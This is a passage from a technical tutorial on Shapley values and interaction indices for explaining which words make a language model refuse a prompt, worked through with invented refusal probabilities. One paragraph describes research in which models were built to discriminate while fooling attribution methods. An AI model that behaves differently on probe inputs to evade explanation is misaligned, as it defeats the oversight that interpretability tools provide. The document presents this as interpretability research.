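| nothing | How do I kill my? | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| "husband" | How do I kill my husband? | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The zero in the last row correctly shows that it makes no difference whether the intended victim is a neighbour or a husband, but it is not evidence that the object of "kill" is irrelevant. Sarpong and Commey make a similar point with the function f = x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1). If masking sets both numbers to 0, the double difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If masking leaves x₁ at 1 and sets only x₂ to 0, the double difference is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0, because the masked state still contains one of the two interacting values.

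Averaging over many substitutes makes the result depend less on any one of them. The experimenter scores the prompt with each substitute and takes the mean as v(S). This compares the original word with a typical member of some pool. If the pool for "neighbour" is "weeds", "lawn", "engine" and "husband", with refusal probabilities of 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.90, the mean is 0.30 and the interaction is 0.60. Used alone, "husband" gives an interaction of 0.00 and each of the other three gives 0.80, so the separate values are worth publishing along with the mean. Averaging takes ten prompts here instead of four, because each of the two coalitions that mask "neighbour" needs four versions. The result still depends on who or what chose the pool.

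A small set of substitutes that a person has checked seems the best choice for finding which words jointly cause a refusal. Each substitute should fit the sentence whether the other feature is present or replaced. "Weeds" passes this test because people both kill and draw weeds. If "thank" had replaced "kill", the fourth prompt would have been "How do I thank my weeds?", and the experimenter would have needed a different noun.

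There is some evidence that the choice of replacement makes little difference in other settings. Amara and colleagues, who replace removed words with ellipses when they test how well an explanation preserves a model's answer, cite earlier work that found no significant difference between deleting words, inserting default tokens and inserting random words. But that work compared performance over many inputs, where differences can average out, so the finding may not hold for four scores from one pair of words, or for refusal.

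### Unnatural prompts and leaking words

These choices reflect a long dispute about what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey set out the main positions as different value functions. Let f be the model's score. A marginal value function takes the replacements from a fixed pool and ignores the words that remain:

v(S) = average of f(kept words, replacements), with the replacements drawn from the pool

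A conditional value function samples plausible text around the words that remain:

v(S) = average of f(text), over natural texts that contain the kept words

Using "weeds" every time is the marginal approach with a pool of one word. The two value functions agree only if the features are statistically independent, and words in a sentence rarely are. According to a theorem that Sarpong and Commey paraphrase, the Shapley values of two perfectly correlated features can differ by an arbitrarily large factor between the two definitions.

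The objection to marginal masking is that it makes text unnatural. A replacement pool that ignores context can produce "How do I kill my umbrella?", and deletion and placeholder tokens produce even stranger prompts. The model wasn't trained on such inputs, so Sarpong and Commey call its behaviour on them "extrapolation, not interpretation". They describe work by Hooker and colleagues showing that masking unimportant features can lower the score solely because the model handles damaged inputs poorly.

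Unfamiliar inputs also let a developer hide how a model behaves. Slack and colleagues, in another study that Sarpong and Commey describe, built models that discriminated on realistic data but not on the artificial inputs used by two popular attribution methods, so the explanations showed no sign of discrimination. A developer is unlikely to disguise the cause of a refusal this way by accident, but the study shows that an attribution can be correct about masked prompts and still be wrong about normal ones.

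Qin and colleagues argue that a small number of interactions is enough to reproduce a model's scores if, among other conditions, the model performs well on masked inputs and becomes more confident as more of the input is visible. Refusal may not follow that pattern. For example, a model that refuses "How do I kill my?" but answers "How do I kill my weeds?" becomes less likely to refuse when the missing word is restored.

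Sampling plausible replacements avoids strange prompts, but it lets information leak from the kept words into the gaps. Suppose a model refuses all prompts containing "bomb" and no others, and the features are "detonate" and "bomb" in the prompt "How do I detonate a bomb?" When the experimenter masks "bomb", the sampler fills the gap using the rest of the sentence. Because "detonate" makes "bomb" a likely choice, the sampler puts it back in, say, 60 per cent of the samples.

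| Features kept | Refusal with a fixed replacement | Refusal with sampled text |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "detonate" | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| "bomb" | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| both | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Interaction** | **0.0** | **−0.6** |

A fixed replacement such as "kettle" gives the correct result that "bomb" has an effect of 1.0, "detonate" has none, and the two do not interact. With sampled text, "detonate" appears to raise refusal by 0.6 and to be partly redundant with "bomb". This model ignores "detonate" completely, so the apparent redundancy comes from how the two words are used in English.

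The 0.6 obtained by sampling correctly measures how well somebody who had seen only "detonate" could predict the refusal, but it does not help a developer decide which word to change. Sampling also requires a second model to write the text, and Sarpong and Commey note that the experimenter has to verify that model too.

For refusals, leakage seems the more serious fault in principle, because it can make an interaction appear in a model that has none, even when every prompt is natural. In practice, unfamiliar prompts are a bigger problem for anyone who masks words automatically. With one pair of words, the experimenter can avoid both faults by using fixed substitutes and reading all four prompts. Ten features produce 1,024 prompts, so most people will probably manage to read only a random sample.

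### Combinations that cannot form a prompt

Some coalitions produce no valid prompt. Suppose the question is "How do I leave the party without getting caught?" and each of the last three words is a feature. Keeping "without" and deleting the other two gives "How do I leave the party without?", and changing the score can't fix that. The usual solution is to treat the phrase as one feature. If the experimenter needs to separate "without" from "caught", replacing words instead of deleting them can keep the sentence valid, for example with "while" for "without" and "tired" for "caught".

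A different problem arises when several pieces of text are alternatives for the same place, because no prompt can contain two of them. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, build prompts from slots, each of which is either empty or holds one of several pieces of text. They tested how two models completed "3+2=". One slot could hold one of seven instructions, including "Ignore what I say next.", and ten other slots could each hold one worked example, five of them with wrong answers. That makes 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts, compared with 2¹⁷ = 131,072 if all 17 pieces could combine freely.

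A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over coalitions of the other features, and its standard weights are designed for cases where every coalition can occur. Lauziere and colleagues propose weights that depend on how many other pieces can share a prompt with the one in question. An instruction can appear with the ten examples. An example can appear with 16 pieces (the nine other examples and the seven instructions), but with at most ten of them at once. The adjusted Shapley value is a weighted average of the piece's effect on every prompt that could include it. The weights in the paper's printed formula do not sum to 1, so this verbal definition is the safer guide to what they intend.

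If two pieces of a prompt are alternatives for the same slot, such as "neighbour" and "husband", the interaction between them is undefined. No prompt contains both, so v(AB) and the double difference don't exist, and changing the weights doesn't fix this. Each piece can still interact with "kill". Measuring an interaction between the two would require a new prompt with room for both, such as one about killing "my neighbour and my husband", which is a different request.

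Discarding invalid coalitions also lets the experimenter influence the result, even unintentionally. A rule such as "exclude every prompt without a complete sentence" is safe if the experimenter sets it before seeing the scores. Excluding "How do I kill my?" after seeing that it lowers the interaction from 0.80 to 0.20 would be hard to defend, even though the prompt is invalid.

### What a report should state about its masking

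Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on a baseline is a fault only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their result as the one correct attribution. They propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies, with several items on masking. Researchers must report the features and how they grouped them, the baseline or pool of baselines, the value function, how they selected coalitions, and the number of samples and random seeds. They should also report the known faults likely to apply.

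A report on prompts should also give the exact system prompt and chat template and list the words that stayed fixed. If placeholder tokens replaced words, it should identify the token and state whether the network could process it. If a model wrote the substitutes, it should name the model and include its instructions and the substitutes, since another run may produce different ones. It should also give the rule for excluding coalitions and the number excluded. For a claim about a single pair of words, it is most useful to publish all four prompts with their scores, so that readers can quickly judge whether any prompt is odd.

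In the running example, the score is the probability of refusal. The features are the words "kill" and "neighbour", and the rest of the question, the chat template and an empty system prompt stay fixed. When a word is masked, "draw" replaces "kill" and "weeds" replaces "neighbour", with no averaging. All four coalitions form valid questions, and none was excluded. The interaction is 0.80 with "weeds" as the substitute, 0.20 with deletion and 0.00 with "husband".

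## Shapley values for single words

Two words give four scores, few enough to inspect directly, but longer prompts give too many. The Shapley value condenses them into one number per word, which is the word's average effect on the score over all possible orders of adding the words to the prompt. According to *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1953 to define what each player can expect from a cooperative game. Here the players are the words, and the refusal probability is what they produce together.

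### Averaging over orders of arrival

Adding one word to the running example gives "How do I kill my neighbour tonight?" Let K stand for "kill", N for "neighbour" and Q for "tonight". Masking still replaces "kill" with "draw" and "neighbour" with "weeds", and it deletes "tonight". The invented refusal probabilities are v(K) = v(KQ) = 0.10, v(KN) = 0.90 and v(KNQ) = 0.96. The other four coalitions score 0, so "tonight" changes the refusal probability only when "kill" and "neighbour" are both present.

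To find the Shapley values, we start from the fully masked prompt, "How do I draw my weeds?", and restore the words one at a time. We credit each word with the change in refusal probability when it is restored. In the order K, N, Q, the probability goes from 0 to 0.10, then to 0.90, then to 0.96. This is one of six possible orders for the three words.

| Order of arrival | Credit to "kill" | Credit to "neighbour" | Credit to "tonight" |
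|---|---|---|---|
| K, N, Q | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| K, Q, N | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| N, K, Q | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| N, Q, K | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Q, K, N | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Q, N, K | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.52** | **0.42** | **0.02** |

The three values sum to 0.96, the refusal probability of the full question.

The usual formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For word i in a prompt with n features,

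φᵢ = sum, over all coalitions S without i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of words in S, and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. The words in S can arrive before i in |S|! orders, and the remaining words can follow it in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Dividing by n! gives the share of all orders in which exactly the words in S come before i. For "kill", that share is 1/3 when no word comes before it, 1/6 when only "neighbour" does, 1/6 when only "tonight" does, and 1/3 when both do:

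(1/3)(0.10) + (1/6)(0.90) + (1/6)(0.10) + (1/3)(0.96) = 0.52

A method that takes less compute masks one word at a time and leaves the rest of the prompt intact. It needs only four prompts here, and it gives 0.96 for "kill", 0.86 for "neighbour" and 0.06 for "tonight". These add up to 1.88, almost twice the probability we wanted to explain, because most of the refusal probability depends on having both "kill" and "neighbour", and the method counts that part in full for each word. Restoring one word at a time to the fully masked prompt gives 0.10 for "kill" and 0 for the other two, so it misses the joint effect entirely.

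*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) compared the methods on prompts that list a patient's symptoms and ask GPT-4.1 mini for the likely disease. It scored each answer by how closely it resembled the answer to the full list. Agreement between one-at-a-time masking and the Shapley values varied a good deal with the number of symptoms, so this masking isn't a dependable substitute.

### What the four axioms mean for a prompt

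The argument for the Shapley value is that it is provably the only way to divide the score that satisfies four axioms: efficiency, symmetry, null player and linearity.

Efficiency requires the values to add up to v(all words) − v(no words). For a prompt, this is the difference between the refusal probability of the actual question and that of the fully masked one. Naudot and colleagues point out that a language model still responds to an empty prompt, so the experimenter should measure v(no words) instead of assuming that it is zero. The axiom holds because the changes along any single order of adding words sum to v(all words) − v(no words), so their average over all orders does too. This is true even when a word lowers the score, as words such as "poetic" can do for refusal. *SyntaxShap* (2024), a variant that limits coalitions by the grammatical structure of the sentence, attributes its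 failure to satisfy efficiency to scores that can fall as words are added. The limit on coalitions is a more likely cause, since ordinary Shapley values satisfy efficiency even with such scores.

Symmetry requires equal values for two words that make the same difference to every coalition, which rules out giving credit according to position. Restoring the words only from left to right would give "kill" 0.10 and "neighbour" 0.80, while restoring them only from right to left would give "kill" the whole 0.96. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularised Shapley values in machine learning under the name SHAP. They claimed that symmetry was redundant given their other axioms, but van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a counterexample. A fixed left-to-right order is also a counterexample, because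 it satisfies their other axioms but gives all the credit to the second word when two words cause a refusal only together.

A null player is a word that never changes the score, whichever other words are present. By the null player axiom, its Shapley value must be zero. "Tonight" has no effect by itself, but it is not a null player because it adds 0.06 when "kill" and "neighbour" are both present. A word with a Shapley value of zero can still affect the score, because its effects in different contexts can cancel. Suppose "hypothetically" raises the refusal score for a harmless question from 0 to 0.10 and lowers the score for a harmful one from 0.90 to 0.80. With "hypothetically" and the harmful phrase as the two features, the Shapley value of "hypothetically" is ½(0.10) + ½(−0.10) = 0.

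Linearity means that if the score is an average of several scores, each word's Shapley value is the average of its values for those scores. An experimenter who repeats the measurement with five substitutes for "neighbour", or under five system prompts, can therefore average either the scores or the Shapley values and get the same result. Converting probabilities to log-odds is nonlinear, so Shapley values computed on one scale can't be converted to the other.

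Linearity is the hardest of the four axioms to justify. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other conditions. The paper also describes a rule that satisfies the other axioms but not linearity. The rule gives nothing to null players and divides the score equally among everyone else. In the three-word example, it gives 0.32 each to "kill", "neighbour" and "tonight". Nobody would want this as an explanation, so linearity is needed, but more because it excludes bad rules than because it is obviously true of explanations.

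### What one number per word hides

Two words can receive the same Shapley values whether they cause a refusal only together or each word nearly causes it alone. In both pairs below, the prompt with neither word scores 0.

| | Only together | Either nearly enough |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with A alone | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Refusal with B alone | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Refusal with both | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Shapley value of each word** | **0.475** | **0.475** |
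| Drop when one word is masked | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| **Interaction** | **+0.95** | **−0.85** |

The pair in the right-hand column has the same scores as "poison" and "strangle" in the question about doing both to a neighbour. A developer who looked only at the Shapley values could not tell it from a pair of words that are harmless on their own, though the two pairs need different fixes.

The coincidence is easy to explain. With two words, half the orders add A first and half add it second, so

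φ(A) = ½[v(A) − v(neither)] + ½[v(AB) − v(B)]

= [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ × interaction

Each word therefore gets its separate effect plus half of the interaction, which is 0 + 0.475 in one column and 0.90 − 0.425 in the other. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) describes Shapley values as not accounting for interacting effects. More accurately, they include those effects but don't show them separately. Interaction indices are designed to show them separately.

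Masking one word at a time distinguishes the two pairs, with drops of 0.95 and 0.05. However, a drop of 0.05 for each word could also mean that neither word matters much, whereas removing both words from this pair would lower the refusal probability from 0.95 to 0. Comparing the small drops with the larger Shapley values reveals this pair's redundancy, so both are worth reporting. Measuring the drops requires only one extra prompt per word.

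### Estimating the values

Scoring every coalition is rarely practical, so experimenters usually estimate Shapley values from a sample. The most direct method, permutation sampling, follows the definition. The experimenter draws a random order of the words, restores them one at a time in that order, and records how much each word changes the score, then repeats this with new orders. A word's estimate is the average change it produced. Every order starts with the same fully masked prompt and ends with the same complete prompt, so 100 orders of 30 words need at most 2,902 prompts.

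The number of orders needed depends on how much a word's effect varies with context. In the three-word example, the credit to "kill" has a standard deviation of 0.42 across the six orders, so the average of 100 random orders would have a standard error of about 0.04. For "tonight", the standard error would be about 0.003. If no words interacted, each word would make the same change in every order, and one order would be enough. The recorded changes are worth keeping because a wide spread is a sign of interaction, which the average doesn't show.

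Randomness in the model's answers is a separate problem because it can stop the Shapley values from adding up to the difference in score between the full and the masked prompt. In the sum of all the words' values, each intermediate coalition's score appears with both a plus and a minus sign, and the two normally cancel. Naudot and colleagues show that they may not cancel if the experimenter samples a new answer each time the coalition comes up. Storing one score per coalition and reusing it restores the sum, and for ten words it also reduces the exact calculation from 10,240 model calls to 1,024. Naudot and colleagues warn that stored scores can make the model look less random than it is. This is less of a concern if the stored score is an average over several answers.

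KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, replaces the orders with a regression. The surrogate is a sum with one coefficient per word:

g(S) = φ₀ + the sum of φᵢ over the words i in S

The regression chooses the coefficients that bring g(S) as close as possible to v(S), using squared errors and a special set of weights. For n features, a coalition of size s has the weight

(n − 1) / [(number of coalitions of size s) × s × (n − s)]

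The formula divides by zero for the empty and the complete coalition, so the surrogate must match those two scores exactly. With ten words, a coalition of one or nine words counts 70 times as much as a coalition of five. Lundberg and Lee proved that fitting all coalitions with these weights gives the exact Shapley values, and van Batenburg has since filled gaps in the proof. Fitting only a sample of coalitions gives an estimate, but it uses each score to estimate every word's value. Lundberg and Lee found that this needed fewer model runs than direct sampling for similar accuracy.

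The regression also shows what the single numbers leave out. In the three-word example, all six intermediate coalitions have equal weight, and the best-fitting coefficients are indeed 0.52, 0.42 and 0.02. The surrogate predicts a refusal probability of 0.42 for "How do I draw my neighbour?", which the model never refuses, and 0.54 for "How do I kill my weeds tonight?", where the true probability is 0.10. Better estimation would not remove these errors, because no other sum of separate word effects that matches the full and masked prompts has a smaller weighted error.

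Malmqvist (2026), in *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, used KernelSHAP to study how 100 common adjectives in a prompt affect five models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The score was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and each regression used 200 sampled coalitions. With only two binary results per coefficient, the values for a single question must be very noisy. Averages over many questions are less noisy but small. For GPT-4o mini, "academic" averaged −0.006 when the adjectives came before the question and +0.009 when they came after. The method would work better for refusal with fewer words and a continuous score.

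*TokenSHAP*, one of two earlier methods that adapted Shapley values to generated text, scores every prompt with one token missing, plus a random sample of other coalitions. For each token, it then takes the average score of the prompts that contain it and subtracts the average score of those that don't. Even with all coalitions included, this is not the Shapley value, because it weights every coalition equally instead of by how many orders of adding the words produce it. The result is closer to the Banzhaf value, a related measure. For "kill", "neighbour" and "tonight", equal weights give 0.515, 0.415 and 0.015, which sum to 0.945 instead of 0.96.

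The difference is small in that case but can be large with few samples. If we use only the three prompts that each lack one word, TokenSHAP's subtraction gives "tonight" a value of −0.85 before rescaling, although "tonight" never lowers refusal. Each prompt that contains "tonight" lacks either "kill" or "neighbour", and the subtraction attributes the resulting drop in refusal to "tonight". The ranking of the three words is still correct. TokenSHAP's main test inserted random words into ordinary prompts, and the original words scored 0.033 higher in importance on average than the inserted ones. Random scores should show no gap but produced one of 0.017, so this is rather weak support for the method.

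In *TextGenSHAP*, Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023) applied permutation sampling to questions about long documents, replacing masked text with padding tokens. They first scored whole documents, then sentences within the important documents, then words within the important sentences. This and several ways of speeding up the model cut the time for token-level explanations from hours to minutes. Their score was the probability of each answer the model generated, and they counted only increases in it. If this score were applied to refusal, a word that makes refusal less likely, such as "poetic", would get no negative credit for the refusal, only positive credit for whatever answer replaced it.

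### Whether the values have a causal meaning

The axioms determine how to divide a score, but they do not establish that a word's share measures what the word caused. Kumar and colleagues object that a Shapley value doesn't correspond to any particular action. In the three-word example, the Shapley value of "kill" is 0.52, but restoring the word raises the refusal probability by 0.10, 0.90 or 0.96, depending on which other words are present. A user who wants to know whether the model would have answered without "kill" needs the score of "How do I draw my neighbour tonight?", which is 0.

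They also argue that people care about the difference between necessary and sufficient causes, which dividing up credit obscures. Suppose "neighbour" is a third feature in the question about poisoning and strangling, and the model never refuses when "weeds" replaces it. Then "neighbour" is necessary for refusal, and either verb is nearly sufficient when "neighbour" is present. The Shapley values are about 0.62 for "neighbour" and 0.17 for each verb. They rank the necessary word first, but a reader can't tell from them that it is necessary.

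The uniqueness theorem applies only after someone has chosen the value function, and different choices can give the same word different Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the range of possible value functions makes the uniqueness result meaningless in practice. Three ways of masking "neighbour" illustrate this, using the same invented model and the two-word question about killing a neighbour.

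| In place of "neighbour" | Shapley value of "kill" | Shapley value of "neighbour" |
|---|---|---|
| "weeds" | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| nothing | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| "husband" | 0.90 | 0.00 |

All three rows satisfy all four axioms. Shapley values also depend on how the prompt is divided into features. If two words cause a refusal only together, each gets half the credit. If a tokenizer splits one of them into two pieces, and the refusal requires both pieces, the other word's share falls to a third.

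Sundararajan and Najmi also point out that the axioms apply to the value function, which can behave differently from the model. They examined a linear model of diabetes progression that did not use seven of its ten features. When they defined absence by conditioning on the remaining features, the unused ones still received non-zero values because they were correlated with features the model used. Similarly, in the earlier "bomb" example with sampled text, "detonate" gets a Shapley value of 0.30 although the model does not use it. This does not violate the null player axiom, since "detonate" does change the output of that value function.

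Some critics reject the approach altogether. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can give zero to a feature that is relevant to a prediction and a non-zero value to an irrelevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that this happens because game theory counts every coalition, while an explanation should leave some out. It concludes that any tool built on Shapley values is fundamentally flawed. That seems too strong, because the proofs show that misleading cases exist but don't show that they are common among prompts. The point about coalitions is a good one, though. A third of the weight behind the 0.52 for "kill" comes from comparing "How do I kill my weeds?" with "How do I draw my weeds?", and neither question is much like the one the model refused.

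Defenders can reply that Shapley values are exact summaries of a stated value function, and that critics fault them for not being something else. Sarpong and Commey take a similar position but add that attributions become causal effects only under further assumptions, which researchers rarely state. The reply is stronger for prompts than for medical or financial records. With fixed substitutes, the experimenter edits the prompt and runs the model again, so each difference in the average is the effect of an edit on the model's output. The 0.52 for "kill" is therefore an average of causal effects. But its weights come from counting the orders in which words can be added, not from how often people ask about killing weeds or neighbours.

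## Measuring the joint effect of two words

When "kill" and "neighbour" are the only features, one double difference measures their interaction. Adding "tonight" as a third feature gives the pair two double differences, 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.00 + 0.00 = 0.80 when "tonight" is masked and 0.96 − 0.10 − 0.00 + 0.00 = 0.86 when it is present. Each further word can also be masked or present, which doubles the number of contexts, so a pair in a ten-word prompt has 256 double differences. An interaction index combines them into one number.

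For words i and j and any set T of other words, the double difference in the context T is

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

In "How do I kill my neighbour tonight?", with the invented scores used so far, the three pairs give six double differences.

| Pair | Third word masked | Third word present |
|---|---|---|
| "kill", "neighbour" | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| "kill", "tonight" | 0.00 | 0.06 |
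| "neighbour", "tonight" | 0.00 | 0.06 |

### Dividends

A set's dividend is the part of the score that appears only when every word in the set is present. We start with single words and work up to larger sets, subtracting from each set's score the dividends of the smaller sets it contains. "Kill" alone raises the refusal probability from 0 to 0.10, so its dividend is 0.10. "Kill" and "neighbour" together give 0.90, and subtracting the 0.10 for "kill" leaves a dividend of 0.80 for the pair. All three words give 0.96, so their dividend is 0.96 − 0.10 − 0.80 = 0.06. The other four sets ("neighbour" alone, "tonight" alone, "neighbour" with "tonight", and "kill" with "tonight") have dividends of zero.

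The general formula does the subtraction in one step by inclusion and exclusion:

a(S) = sum, over all subsets L of S, of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) × v(L)

For the three words, abbreviated K, N and Q as before, this is

a(KNQ) = v(KNQ) − v(KN) − v(KQ) − v(NQ) + v(K) + v(N) + v(Q) − v(none)

= 0.96 − 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.00 + 0.10 + 0.00 + 0.00 − 0.00 = 0.06

A pair's dividend is its double difference when every other word is masked. The three-word dividend is how much the third word changes that double difference, here 0.86 − 0.80 = 0.06.

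Dividends lose no information, but a ten-word prompt has 1,023 of them, and they become noisier as the sets of words grow. If every score has an independent sampling error of the same size, a pair's dividend has twice that error and a three-word dividend has 2.8 times that error, because they combine four and eight scores respectively. A refusal rate of 0.5 measured from ten answers has a standard error of about 0.16, so a three-word dividend built from such scores would have a standard error of about 0.45.

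Most indices therefore stop at pairs, and each must do something with the 0.06 that belongs to no pair.

### Averaging over contexts

The Shapley interaction index treats pairs much as the Shapley value treats words. We shuffle the words into a random order but tie "kill" and "neighbour" together so that they arrive at the same moment, and we record their double difference given the words already there. The index is the average over all orders:

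I(ij) = sum, over all sets T without i and j, of [|T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × Δᵢⱼ(T)

With three words, "tonight" comes before the tied pair in half the orders, so the pair's index is ½(0.80) + ½(0.86) = 0.83. The index for each of the other two pairs is ½(0.00) + ½(0.06) = 0.03.

The idea is older than its use in machine learning. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) reports that Grabisch extended a pairwise index to larger groups in 1997, and that Grabisch and Roubens gave it axioms in 1999. Linearity, symmetry, and the dummy axiom carry over from the Shapley value. Under the dummy axiom, a word that never changes the score interacts with no other word. Under the fourth, the recursive axiom, the interaction of two words is the Shapley value of one when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always masked. If "neighbour" is always present,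 "kill" adds 0.90 or 0.96, and its Shapley value is 0.93. If "neighbour" is always masked, "kill" always adds 0.10, so its Shapley value is 0.10. The difference is again 0.83.

The Banzhaf interaction index averages over all contexts with equal weight. A three-word prompt has only two contexts per pair, so this index gives the same 0.83, 0.03 and 0.03 as the Shapley interaction index, but the two differ in longer prompts. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, write both as weighted sums of dividends. A pair's index is its own dividend plus a share of the dividend of every larger set that contains it. For a set of t words, the share is 1/(t − 1) under the Shapley index and (½)^(t − 2) under the Banzhaf index. A four-word set therefore adds a third of its dividend to each pair it contains under Shapley and a quarter under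 Banzhaf.

With the Banzhaf index, if a tokenizer splits "neighbour" into two features, the interactions of "kill" with the two pieces add up to its interaction with the whole word. This property is useful for text, and the Shapley interaction index does not guarantee it.

Neither index gives values that add up to the refusal probability. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that for single words the Shapley interaction index is just the Shapley value. Those values, 0.52, 0.42 and 0.02, already add up to 0.96, the probability that the model refuses the question. Adding the values for pairs brings the total to 1.85. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) calculate in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* that when a score depends on n features that must all be present, the pairwise values add up to n/2 times the score, so the excess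 can grow without limit. With ten features, the pairwise values add up to five times the score.

### Making words and pairs add up to the score

The simplest repair leaves the pairs alone and corrects the single words. A Shapley value contains half of each of the word's pairwise interactions, so we subtract those halves:

corrected value of i = φᵢ − ½ × (sum of I(ij) over all other words j)

For "kill", this gives 0.52 − ½(0.83 + 0.03) = 0.09. For "neighbour", it gives 0.42 − 0.43 = −0.01, and for "tonight", 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01. The values for words and pairs now add up to 0.07 + 0.89 = 0.96.

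*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) extends this correction to sets of any size under the name n-Shapley values, often abbreviated n-SII. Raising the maximum size by one adds the interactions of the next size and adjusts the values for all smaller sets, using the Bernoulli numbers as coefficients. In the running example, going from pairs to triples adds a sixth of 0.06 to each word and subtracts half of 0.06 from each pair. That gives 0.10, 0 and 0 for the words and 0.80, 0 and 0 for the pairs, which are the dividends. The values always equal the dividends when the maximum size reaches the number of features.

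Dhamdhere and colleagues instead designed a new index, Shapley-Taylor, so that the total would be right from the start. A single word gets its effect when all other words are masked, which is its dividend. For a pair, we shuffle the words without tying any together and average the double difference given the words that come before both members. "Tonight" comes before both "kill" and "neighbour" in a third of the orders, so that pair gets (2/3)(0.80) + (1/3)(0.86) = 0.82. The other pairs get 0.02 each, so the pairs sum to 0.86. "Kill" gets 0.10 and the other words get zero, which brings the total to 0.96. The index replaces the recursive axiom with efficiency, which now covers words and pairs together, and an interaction distribution axiom, which prevents a joint effect from being assigned to any set smaller than the maximum size, here two.

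*Faith-Shap* adds a coefficient for every pair of words to the KernelSHAP regression and keeps the same coalition weights. With three words, the best-fitting coefficients are 0.09, −0.01 and −0.01 for the words and 0.83, 0.03 and 0.03 for the pairs, the same as the corrected values above. The surrogate's predictions are off by 0.01 on each of the six partly masked prompts. For "How do I draw my neighbour?", which the model always answers, it predicts a refusal probability of −0.01, compared with 0.42 from the single-word surrogate in the previous section.

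| Index | "kill" | "neighbour" | "tonight" | K and N | K and Q | N and Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.515 | 0.415 | 0.015 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.835 |
| n-SII | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

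"Tonight" has a value of −0.01 even though it does not lower the refusal probability in any prompt. The method assigned half of the 0.06 to each of the three pairs, for a total of 0.09, so the values for the single words had to be lower by 0.03 in total. A small negative value beside large interactions can result from this kind of adjustment.

All the differences in the table come from how the indices share the single dividend of 0.06. Their rules are easier to compare when the dividend is 1.

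| Index | Three-word dividend: each word | Each pair | Four-word dividend: each word | Each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| n-SII | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/5 | 3/10 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |

In the last three rows the shares add up to 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues use a similar example to criticise the correction. Their score adds 1 for each of three features that is present, plus c when all three are present. They report the corrected single-feature terms as 1 − c/3, but their formula gives 1 − c/6, and only that value makes the total correct. Their objection still holds, because a large enough c makes these terms negative even though every feature raises the score.

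Bordt and von Luxburg proved that if no set of more than two features has a nonzero dividend, then n-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all return the dividends. So if these indices give different values for a pair of words, some set of three or more words must have a joint effect.

Any published value should also be accompanied by the maximum set size. *SHAP-IQ* (2023), which sets out the indices' axioms side by side, notes that most of the indices change when this maximum changes. For example, Shapley-Taylor gives "kill" and "neighbour" a value of 0.82 when the maximum is two words and 0.80 when it is three.

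### When a pairwise index misreports three words

A three-word dividend of 0.06 matters little next to a pair's dividend of 0.80, but it matters more when the three-word dividend dominates. For example, "secretly", "poison" and "husband" in the question "How do I secretly poison my husband?" could be replaced with "quickly", "photograph" and "rats", respectively. One hypothetical model refuses only when all three original words are present. Another refuses when at least two are present, so it also declines to explain how to secretly photograph a husband or quickly poison one. Both models refuse the full question every time.

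| | Refuses only with all three | Refuses with any two |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor: each word, each pair | 0, 0.33 | 0, 0.33 |
| Faith-Shap and n-SII: each word, each pair | −0.17, 0.50 | 0.33, 0 |
| Dividends: each pair, all three | 0, 1 | 1, −2 |

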